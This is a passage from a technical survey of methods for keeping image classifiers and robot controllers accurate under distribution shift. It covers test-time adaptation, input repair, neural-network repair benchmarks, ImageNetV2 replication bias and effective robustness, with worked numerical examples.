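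Each remedy has settings to choose, but a deployed system has no labels to guide the choice. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared methods when researchers select the settings without test labels. Only a method that resets the network at every step was robust to how the settings were selected. The selection strategies that worked consistently needed either a few labelled test images or the original training data. According to *BoTTA* (2025), TTAB, a benchmark of ten methods, also found that the methods are sensitive to their settings, depend on the model and have limited robustness across shifts. A few labelled images from the new hospital would therefore be valuable even to a team that adapts without labels, since they could reveal a collapse.

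Unlabelled images can provide a rougher warning. Press and colleagues (2024) adapt a network for 1,000 steps and count how many of its predictions on the first 1,000 images change, giving more weight to those that were confident at the start. Many changes suggest that the images were poorly clustered initially. After calibrating the count on known corruptions, they used it to estimate the original network's accuracy on 23 datasets, with an average error of 5.75 percentage points. A team could use this estimate to recognise a severe shift, but it does not measure the adapted network's accuracy.

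Speed matters too, because the gradient step delays the next prediction. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* feeds images to each method at a constant rate, so a slow method misses some. Under this rule, SHOT (2020) beats SAR (2023). *Tempora* (2026) extends timed tests to nine methods, three of which need no gradients.

### Replacing an unfamiliar input

The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and alter its input. *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool called InputReflector. When a classifier misclassifies an unusually bright 7 as a 1, the tool searches the training set for a similar digit and uses that digit's label instead.

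InputReflector adds two networks that turn each image into a list of numbers, so that the tool can measure the distance between images. It uses the first network to measure how far a new image is from the nearest training image. If the distance is small, the original classifier handles the image. If it is very large, the tool flags the image for a person to check. Images in between count as deviating, which should mean they show a familiar object in an unfamiliar way. For these, the tool uses the second network to find the closest training image and returns that image's label.

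Training such a network requires examples of what should be close and what should be far apart. The basic loss compares an image A with one of the same class, P, and one of another class, N:

$$L = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

If d(A, P) is 0.4, d(A, N) is 0.7 and the margin α is 0.5, the loss is 0.2. Training continues until the image from the other class is at least 0.5 farther from A than the image from the same class. The second network uses an extended version of this loss that also pushes images of different wrong classes apart.

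In tests on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the tool detected 75.53% of deviating images, and Xiao and colleagues report a 30.78% improvement in accuracy over the original models. They also report no loss on ordinary images, which still go to the original classifier. Part of the gain probably comes from data augmentation, because the additional networks learn from blurred and otherwise altered images, which the original models did not, and the second one acts as a classifier. The tool also needs the training images at run time, which would be a problem for a hospital that is not allowed to share its scans.

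### Learning a sequence of corrections

In *DC4L*, Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) try to undo the corruption itself. Their system, SuperStAR, applies a sequence of image operations, such as contrast adjustment, until a batch of images resembles clean ones. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other.

For example, if brightness alone describes each image, three clean images might have values of 80, 100 and 120, and three foggy ones 140, 150 and 160. Matching them in order gives differences of 60, 50 and 40, so the distance, which is their average, is 50. Darkening the foggy images by 50 gives 90, 100 and 110, which reduces the distance to 6.7. Doubling the spread of these values around 100 then reduces the distance to zero. The order and strength of the operations matter, and trying every sequence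 would take too long.

SuperStAR learns a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a reward. The policy chooses the next operation using only the average brightness, standard deviation and entropy of the images in a batch. The reward increases as the distance between the batch and a clean validation set shrinks, with a penalty for altering the images too much. Developers do not know the real corruption in advance, so they train the policy on substitutes and rely on it to generalise. In use, the system stops once the distance has fallen far enough or another operation brings too little improvement. A separate classifier also stops it when the distance is unlikely to be a good guide to accuracy.

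SuperStAR raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C by up to 14.21 points, and it also improved classifiers trained with augmentation. Its largest gains were 9.81 points on combinations of corruptions and 8.25 on CIFAR-100-C. Updating batch statistics alone raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy by 11.5 points without any policy to train, but SuperStAR can also be used with networks that have no batch normalisation.

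The theory only partly supports the method. Lin and colleagues prove that the rise in error cannot exceed a multiple of the total variation distance between clean and corrected images, which is the D(P, Q) in Yoo and Yoon's bound. But the reward uses the Wasserstein distance, which can be small when the total variation distance is large. Two sets of images can also match in brightness and contrast after the corruption has destroyed the details that distinguish one class from another. The method also assumes that the shift lasts long enough to collect a batch and correct it, as snowfall usually does but the glare at a tunnel exit may not.

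### Control policies that repair themselves

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, October 2026) applies adaptation without labels to simulated walking robots. The controller is an ensemble of recurrent networks, each of which receives input from a different random subset of the sensors. If one sensor fails, only the networks that use it receive bad data, and the outputs of the others can guide their adaptation.

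Each member proposes an action with a mean and a variance, and the controller combines the proposals one by one. If the combined proposal so far has mean m and variance v, and the next member's has mean mₙ and variance vₙ, then

$$k = \frac{v}{v+v_n}, \qquad m \leftarrow m + k\,(m_n - m), \qquad v \leftarrow (1-k)\,v + k\,v_n$$

Suppose one member outputs an action of 0.2 with a variance of 0.04, and another, affected by a faulty sensor, outputs 1.0 with a variance of 0.36. Then k is 0.1 and the combined action is 0.28, close to the more certain member's output. The controller carries out an action based on this consensus and also uses the consensus as a training label for every member. Less certain members get more weight in this training (0.97 against 0.59 in the example). The controller updates the members after every step the robot takes.

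Lemmel and colleagues added a constant error to one joint sensor of a four-legged robot, which left it unable to walk. Ensembles whose members received data from 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered to nearly their original performance over 100 episodes of fine-tuning. An ensemble whose members received data from every sensor did not, and neither did any ensemble without fine-tuning. When a sensor failed completely, recovery was only partial. Under slowly growing noise, a two-legged robot travelled farther with fine-tuning than without it.

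The idea is related to a method that trains language models to agree with the majority of their own answers. Like Tent, both methods treat a model's own output as correct. The masked ensemble has more reason to do so, because some of its members have not seen the faulty data, whereas every copy of a foggy photograph is foggy. That advantage would shrink if several sensors failed together, which Lemmel and colleagues have not tested. They also have not tried the method on a physical robot, which could fall and damage itself long before completing 100 episodes.

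## Sixteen repair methods tested under one protocol

Most of the repair scores so far come from each method's inventors, who chose their own datasets, networks and failures. For the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, You and colleagues tested sixteen methods under the same protocol. The methods had to repair ordinary errors, not errors caused by a shift, so the results mainly show how well repair works under stricter testing and how many new errors it causes.

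The sixteen methods fall into three groups, according to how much of a network each one changes. Six whole-model methods, including FSGMix and DeepRepair, retrain or fine-tune all the weights. Two layer-level methods work on one part of the network; one of them, REASSURE, patches single linear regions. Eight neuron-level methods, including Arachne, look for the weights or units at fault and change those.

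### Separate images for repair, selection and testing

The comparison used five datasets, each with its own network.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before repair (%) | Validation images | Repair images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet5 | 97.9 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| UTKFace | FaceNet | 90.3 | 1,975 | 1,976 | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 86.2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
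| CIFAR-10S | ResNet18 | 65.5 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 71.7 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

UTKFace contains photographs of faces, here in two classes, and CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 with both colour and greyscale images. A method that needs extra data may learn only from the repair images. The validation images are used to choose which version of the repaired network to keep, and the test images are used only for the final score. You et al. ran every method three times on each dataset.

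They introduced these splits because some earlier papers, including those on FSGMix and DeepRepair, had repaired models using test or validation data or, like Ren and colleagues, had chosen the best model by its test-set performance. This is data leakage, in which information from the test images influences the repair or the choice of model.

Choosing a model by its test accuracy favours versions that scored well by chance. Suppose twenty saved versions all have a true accuracy of 25%, and the test set has 1,000 images. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 points, so the best of the twenty would score about 27.5% if their errors were independent. Versions from a single training run make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller.

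Failures used for repair can come from a test set, as long as the final test images play no part in the repair or the selection. You and colleagues made their own repair sets by splitting the original test data in half. Their ImageNet experiment has a less serious weakness. They took its validation images from the training set of a pretrained network they had downloaded, so the network had presumably seen them before. The test scores are still uncontaminated, but those validation images are a poor guide to which repaired version will do best on new images.

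### Repair rates, regressions and failed runs

Of the 80 combinations of method and dataset, 63 worked. The table gives the averages for these.

| Type of method | Working combinations | Relative change in accuracy (%) | Repair rate (%) | Negative flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 25 of 30 | +0.17 | 14.8 | 1.94 |
| Neuron-level | 32 of 40 | −1.01 | 7.3 | 1.72 |
| Layer-level | 6 of 10 | −0.50 | 6.0 | 0.94 |

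Whole-model methods corrected about twice as many unseen errors as the others. However, the averages leave out five cases in which a method reduced accuracy by more than 10%, all with whole-model methods. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections are easier to make, caused a drop this large on three of the five datasets. The layer-level average covers only two methods, neither of which ran on ImageNet, and does not include ArchRepair or APRNN.

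Only 11 of the 63 working combinations corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy. A high repair rate alone can be misleading. On CIFAR-10S, Editable Training corrected 36.5% of the errors, or about 12.6% of all test images, but it caused new errors on about 12.4%, so accuracy hardly changed. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, corrected no errors on four datasets and caused no new ones.

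The methods were less effective on larger networks. The best result was on LeNet5, the smallest network, where a method called Apricot corrected 74% of the errors. Apricot trains 20 extra networks on parts of the training data, then moves the original weights towards those of the networks that classify a failing input correctly. This took almost 14 hours on MNIST and 227 hours on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it ruined the network. The layer-level repairs that worked took less than five minutes.

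Network size may not be the only cause of the decline, because each network had a different dataset, so the number of classes and the difficulty of the images changed too. LeNet5 misclassified only about 105 of its 5,000 test images, so a few dozen corrections are enough for a high repair rate.

### Few regressions and few repairs from FSGMix and DeepRepair

The repair rates here are shares of the network's original errors, despite the formula that You and colleagues print, so they are tied to the other two measures. If e is the error rate before the repair, then

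$$\text{change in accuracy} = e \times \text{repair rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

For Apricot on MNIST, this gives 2.1% × 0.74 − 0.39%, or about 1.16 percentage points, which matches the reported gain.

The next table shows the results for FSGMix and DeepRepair in percent. The equation gives the four repair rates marked ≈.

| Dataset | FSGMix, repair rate | FSGMix, negative flip rate | DeepRepair, repair rate | DeepRepair, negative flip rate |
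|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.8 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 0.37 |
| UTKFace | ≈ 2.2 | 0.05 | 7.2 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ≈ 0.3 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10S | 1.7 | 0.49 | ≈ 0.2 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet | ≈ 13.0 | 3.51 | 4.9 | 1.02 |

On most datasets, FSGMix and DeepRepair left nearly all predictions unchanged. The CIFAR-10 network got 689 of its 5,000 test images wrong. FSGMix corrected about two of these and caused less than one new error per run, while DeepRepair corrected about 19 and caused about 12. You et al. attribute the low number of new errors to fine-tuning, which in these methods shifts the distribution of the training data only slightly.

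The type of error probably matters as well. DeepRepair copies the look of failing images, and FSGMix learns which alterations suit them. An ordinary test photograph that a network gets wrong usually has the same lighting, noise and sharpness as one it gets right, so there is little for either method to learn. The selection rule may also favour versions that differ little from the original network, since these will score best on ordinary validation images if fine-tuning lowers accuracy on them.

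FSGMix's result on ImageNet supports the idea that regressions depend on how much the network changes. FSGMix corrected the predictions for about 920 of the 25,000 test images and made about 880 correct predictions wrong, for a net gain of around 40. The method was the same, but many more predictions changed. This result is also an exception to the decline with network size, and You and colleagues recommend both methods for large models.

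### Adversarial attacks in place of fog

The repair and test images are random halves of the same data, so none of these figures measures how well a method repairs failures caused by distribution shift. Yu and colleagues designed DeepRepair for failures caused by weather, blur and noise, so its low repair rates here do not contradict its gains on corrupted images.

The comparison's measure of robustness is the success rate of adversarial attacks, which is the share of test images that the repaired network classifies correctly until an attacker adds a tiny change designed to mislead it. Fog changes an image far more and doesn't target the network's weaknesses, so a repair that helps against one may not help against the other. DeepRepair, for example, raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by about 2% in relative terms, but it more than halved the mean corruption error on CIFAR-10-C when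 Zhang and colleagues re-tested it on a different network.

Apricot reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 by 68%, to 20.9%. You et al. recommend Apricot and Editable Training for tasks such as autonomous driving, where a network must withstand both noise and attacks. Their evidence supports the recommendation for attacks but not for noise. The same protocol could test noise if someone split the photographs into separate repair and test sets, then added fog to both.

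### Trying to repair a car classifier without regressions

A company updating a working system may care more about avoiding new errors than about the repair rate. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, by Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), describes an attempt at Fujitsu to repair a network without introducing any. They note that many customers are not IT experts and may expect the same guarantees as for conventional software. The network sorted car images into seven classes for possible security uses, and Fujitsu had collected 10,186 images.

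The team distinguished two requirements. The weaker one is that overall accuracy must not fall. The stricter one is that no image of the targeted kind that was right before the repair may be wrong after it. Their tool, NeuRecoverLite, resembles Arachne in that it picks a small number of weights and searches for better values. It scores each candidate by

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{N_{\text{patched}}}{N_{\text{failing}}} + \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{intact}}}{N_{\text{sample}}} + \text{terms for the loss}$$

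As in Arachne's formula, N_patched counts corrected failures and N_intact counts images that stay correct, but here the counts are divided by the number of images checked. A larger α penalises regressions more. One option sets a candidate's fitness to zero if it breaks any image in the sample.

Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs each, on three tasks:

- For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not prevent every individual regression.
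- For front and back views, they met both requirements, with a small gain in accuracy.
- For front and back views that were rare in training but common in the repair data, an artificial shift, they also met both requirements, but the gain was smaller still.

When the team allowed no regressions on the training and test data, the search corrected very few failures, sometimes one or none, and some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Raising α led to fewer new errors but also fewer corrections.

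Surprisingly, checking more images that the model already classified correctly made regressions more common. With α at 6 and a sample of 500, each broken image lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012. With 1,000 images, it lowers the score by only 0.006. If there were 50 failures, each correction would raise the score by 0.02. Leaving the loss aside, the search could then accept three broken images per correction with the larger sample but only one with the smaller. A team that enlarges the sample should therefore raise α in proportion, to keep the penalty per broken image the same.

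The successes may also look better than they are, because Nakagawa and colleagues searched for settings by hand and present the cases with the fewest regressions on test data. FSGMix's experiment raises the same concern about selection. Even a fair test could not prove that a repair never causes regressions. If a repaired network makes no errors on 1,000 new images that the original network got right, the true regression rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

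The full NeuRecover tool uses earlier versions of a network to find weights that are safe to change. In the comparison of sixteen methods, it worked on three datasets and caused more regression faults than Arachne on all of them. On MNIST, its negative flip rate was 1.38%, against 0.41% for Arachne. Regressions therefore need to be counted even when a method is designed to control them.

Another option is to keep the old network and combine its predictions with those of the repaired one. You et al. tried five ways of doing this, such as averaging the two networks' probabilities for each label. In their example, a face classifier repaired with Apricot, combining the networks reduced regression faults and kept accuracy relatively high. However, the system has to run both networks on every image, and the repaired one still contains its new errors.

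### Why companies have not adopted these methods

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from various fields. The later comparison cites these interviews for two reasons why industry has not adopted repair methods. Developers do not trust results from inconsistent and sometimes improper experiments, and they fear that a method focused on correcting errors will damage other properties, such as fairness or compatibility with the previous version.

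The comparison partly supports both concerns. No method was among the best on every measure. One layer-level method worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44% on UTKFace, though most methods had little effect on fairness. Many methods are also hard to get working. You et al. found 36 methods and had to exclude 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them.

Developers may also need a diagnosis more than an automatic repair. In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers with practical experience, one of whom had also worked in industry. The sample is too small to represent developers in general. The participants said badly formatted or inconsistent input data was one of the most common sources of failure, and changing the weights would not properly fix that. Some relied on print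 statements and their own scripts to find faults.

One participant's model was especially inaccurate on names that sounded like they came from a particular ethnic group. The participant found more datasets with many such names and retrained the model. Participants also doubted that a single tool could handle testing, debugging and repair, because it would rest on many assumptions and be hard to maintain as the data changed.

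## Testing on newly collected photographs: ImageNetV2 and the 204-model study

Most of the experiments so far used corruptions added by a program. To test classifiers under natural shifts, some researchers have collected new images for a familiar test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Others have gathered pictures that differ from the training data in a known respect, such as style or country of origin.

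### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had tuned classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, so high scores might have reflected adaptation to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two graduate students checked the labels. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues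 then chose ten photographs per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images. These 10,000 photographs make up ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new images. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
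| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Chance accounts for only about one point on a test set of 10,000 images. The models also kept almost the same ranking, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

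$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Both slopes are above 1, so recent models gained more accuracy on the new images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if years of tuning had fitted them to the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder, although their test could not detect overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

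### Why a harder test set gives a straight line

They illustrate the pattern with a simple model. Each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each classifier has a skill s. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and a classifier labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), its accuracy on the whole test set is

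$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Suppose σ² is 3 for both test sets, so the denominator is 2, and the mean difficulty is 0 for the old images and 1 for the new ones. A classifier with skill 2 scores Φ(1) = 84.1% on the old images and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% on the new ones. A classifier with skill 3 scores 93.3% and 84.1%. The more skilled classifier leads by 9.2 points on the old images and 15.0 on the new ones, so greater difficulty alone can produce a slope well above 1.

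Converting both accuracies back to z values with the inverse function Φ⁻¹ makes their relation in this model exactly linear. Statisticians call this a probit scale. In the example, the z value is always 0.5 lower on the new images than on the old ones. The real accuracies also fit a line better on this scale.

Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs, which gave them direct evidence that difficulty matters. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in their experiment.

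| Photographs chosen for each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, yet the choice of photographs changed average accuracy by 14 points. The gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested was about the same size.

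### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matched photographs were harder than the originals, although the matching was meant to make them about equally easy. This happened because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph.

Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and every coin in the second is fair. If someone flips each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the first pile, but about half of their later flips will be tails. Most Flickr search results are poorer examples of their class than the images that passed ImageNet's filter, so a Flickr photograph that eight of ten workers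 selected is more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet photograph with the same score.

In their simplest model of this bias, the selection frequencies in the new test set follow a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+c}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{c}{n+c}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here n is the number of workers per photograph, and c is a constant that depends on how the true selection frequencies are distributed. If c is 4, ten workers give a test set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. Forty workers would give one that is 91% like ImageNet.

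Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new photographs were harder to match to their labels. Adjusting for these frequencies reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also corrected for the noise that remained with 40 workers per image reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

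Most of the drop therefore comes from how the photographs were selected. This may explain why new batch statistics and Tent did not help on ImageNetV2, since a less typical picture of a throne has no fog or noise to correct for. However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports that people in another experiment were about equally accurate on both sets.

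### Effective robustness

If a harder test set lowers every model's accuracy along the same line, a robust model should lie above that line. Taori, Dave and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 study just mentioned, call the distance effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on standard test images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The line is fit on a scale similar to the probit scale, using models that had no special training for robustness.

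The table applies the formula to two invented models, using the simpler line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2. For model A, the prediction is 1.11 × 76 − 20.2, or 64.2%.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76.0 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 3.8 |
| B | 84.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

Model B is more accurate than Model A on both sets of images, but its accuracy on the shifted images is only what its standard accuracy predicts. Model A does better on the shifted images than predicted, which suggests that something in its training helps specifically with the shift.

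Effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. Suppose A's developers made it by modifying a network that scored 80.0% on standard images and 68.6% on shifted ones. The modification would have given A effective robustness but lowered both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is how much the modification changes accuracy on shifted images. A repair's generalisation is the same subtraction. A useful method should have both effective and relative robustness above zero.

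### 204 models on natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, though these counts add up to 194 rather than 204. The robustness methods included special data augmentation, changes to the network's design, and adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it.

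The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from two collections of videos. A line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on each set accounted for nearly all the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2, 95% on ObjectNet, and 95% and 83% on the two sets of video frames. Most models with a robustness method were also close to the line.

The main exceptions were models trained on more data, but their gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. Two networks that used the same Google collection of 300 million images scored 1.1 and −0.2. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet. Those with less data were less accurate on both test sets but stayed on the line, so the amount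 of data alone does not explain the exceptions, though more varied data might. All the models date from 2020 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to models trained on later, much larger datasets.

Another test used two collections of video frames to measure whether a network classifies nearby frames consistently. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. But for the ResNet-50 design, their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary training gave higher accuracy even on the hardest frames.

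Taori and colleagues tested whether gains on synthetic shifts carry over to natural ones by comparing models' effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with their results on image corruptions and adversarial attacks. The correlation was only 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others, but training on them did not substantially improve effective robustness on the newly collected datasets.

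This is limited evidence against synthetic tests. Few models were more than a point or two above the line on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation for any other score to predict. ImageNetV2 also differs from ImageNet mainly in how typical its photographs are, and there is little reason to expect training on noise or blur to help with that. Taori and colleagues found similarly weak relations on their other natural shifts, but none of those shifts consisted of foggy or blurry photographs.

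They also tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural adversarial photographs used in several repair experiments. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The set's creators kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the set is extremely hard for that network and weaker ones but much easier for better ones. A repair that corrects ImageNet-A errors in an old network may therefore add little beyond what a newer network already provides.

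### Artistic renditions, real blur and shopfronts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the idea that synthetic training cannot help with natural shifts. They collected four datasets, two of which can test any ImageNet classifier. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, toys and embroidery, whereas ImageNet's annotators were told to choose only photographs. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that they found by searching Flickr for the name of an object plus the word "blurry".

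They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network that normally compresses pictures or increases their resolution. Before each pass, the program alters this network, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours, textures or smears. The classifier trains on the original and distorted images.

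The table gives error rates in percent for ResNet-50 networks. The synthetic blur column is the average over the four ImageNet-C blurs. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which networks learned to identify types of business from North American shopfronts and then classified French ones.

| Training | Standard images, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Synthetic blur | Real blur | French shopfronts |
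|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| Ten times more labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 | – |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | – |

DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points, with almost no change on standard images. Taori and colleagues confirmed this result, measuring an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Some models trained on more data did better, reaching up to 29.1 points. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram, the source of one such training set, is full of artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not be a distribution shift for models trained on it.

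The blur results are the most direct test of whether ImageNet-C predicts performance on real corruptions. Every method in the table that reduced the error on synthetic blur also reduced it on real blur, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. However, the gains were much smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. The gain from training on more data shrank less, from 6 points to 3.9. With only 1,000 real photographs, differences of a point or less between methods could easily be due to chance.

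Augmentation hardly helped with the shopfronts. A standard network had an error of 27.2% on new North American images and 28.6% on images from an older camera, but 56.7% on images from France, where the buildings and shop designs look different. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points, and DeepAugment raised it by 2.4. The fourth dataset shows clothes that vary in size, angle and how much of them is hidden. There, AugMix raised the score under shift by 2.2 points, but it raised the score on ordinary test images by 2.8, so it did not narrow the gap between the two.

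These results are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues. Augmentation helped when the shift changed textures and fine detail, as in paintings and blurred images. It did little when the objects looked different or the new photographs were less typical. Mintun and colleagues likewise found that, among synthetic corruptions, augmentation helped most on those that resembled the altered training images.

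### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested over 3,000 trained models to see how common these straight lines are. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for on a probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
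| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, least accurate region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, settings, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training images, also followed the same line on CIFAR-10.2.

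To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analyse a simple problem with two classes. The inputs of each class form a round cloud of points in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies σ by γ, and moves the centres by a distance β in a random direction. A linear classifier adds up the input values with fixed weights and chooses a class by the sign of the result. If its accuracy is acc₁ before the shift and acc₂ after it, then

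$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1)$$

The approximation error shrinks as 1/√d, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any direction the classifier uses. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy falls to Φ(0.7) = 75.8%, and one with 97.7% falls to Φ(1.4) = 91.9%. The slope depends only on the shift, so it is the same for every classifier.

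Gaussian noise breaks this rule because it adds the same amount of variation in every direction, whereas the pixel values of real images vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, suppose one classifier uses a single feature with class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another uses a single feature with class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are correct Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the first classifier's accuracy to Φ(1/√1.25) = 81.4% and the second's to Φ(0.1/√0.26) = 57.8%.

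If the noise were proportional to each feature's variation, both classifiers would lose the same amount of accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise that varied in the same directions as CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

Many of the repair experiments used noise on CIFAR-10. Networks with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly in accuracy on such images, so a repair method can improve it a lot without making the network better overall. The same method might gain almost nothing on ImageNetV2. Miller and colleagues also found that the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so the room for improvement may depend on the dataset as well as the corruption.

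The tissue images in Camelyon17 are a naturally occurring exception. Among networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong augmentation reduced this variation but did not remove it, so a hospital could not use standard test scores to choose a safe network.

### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

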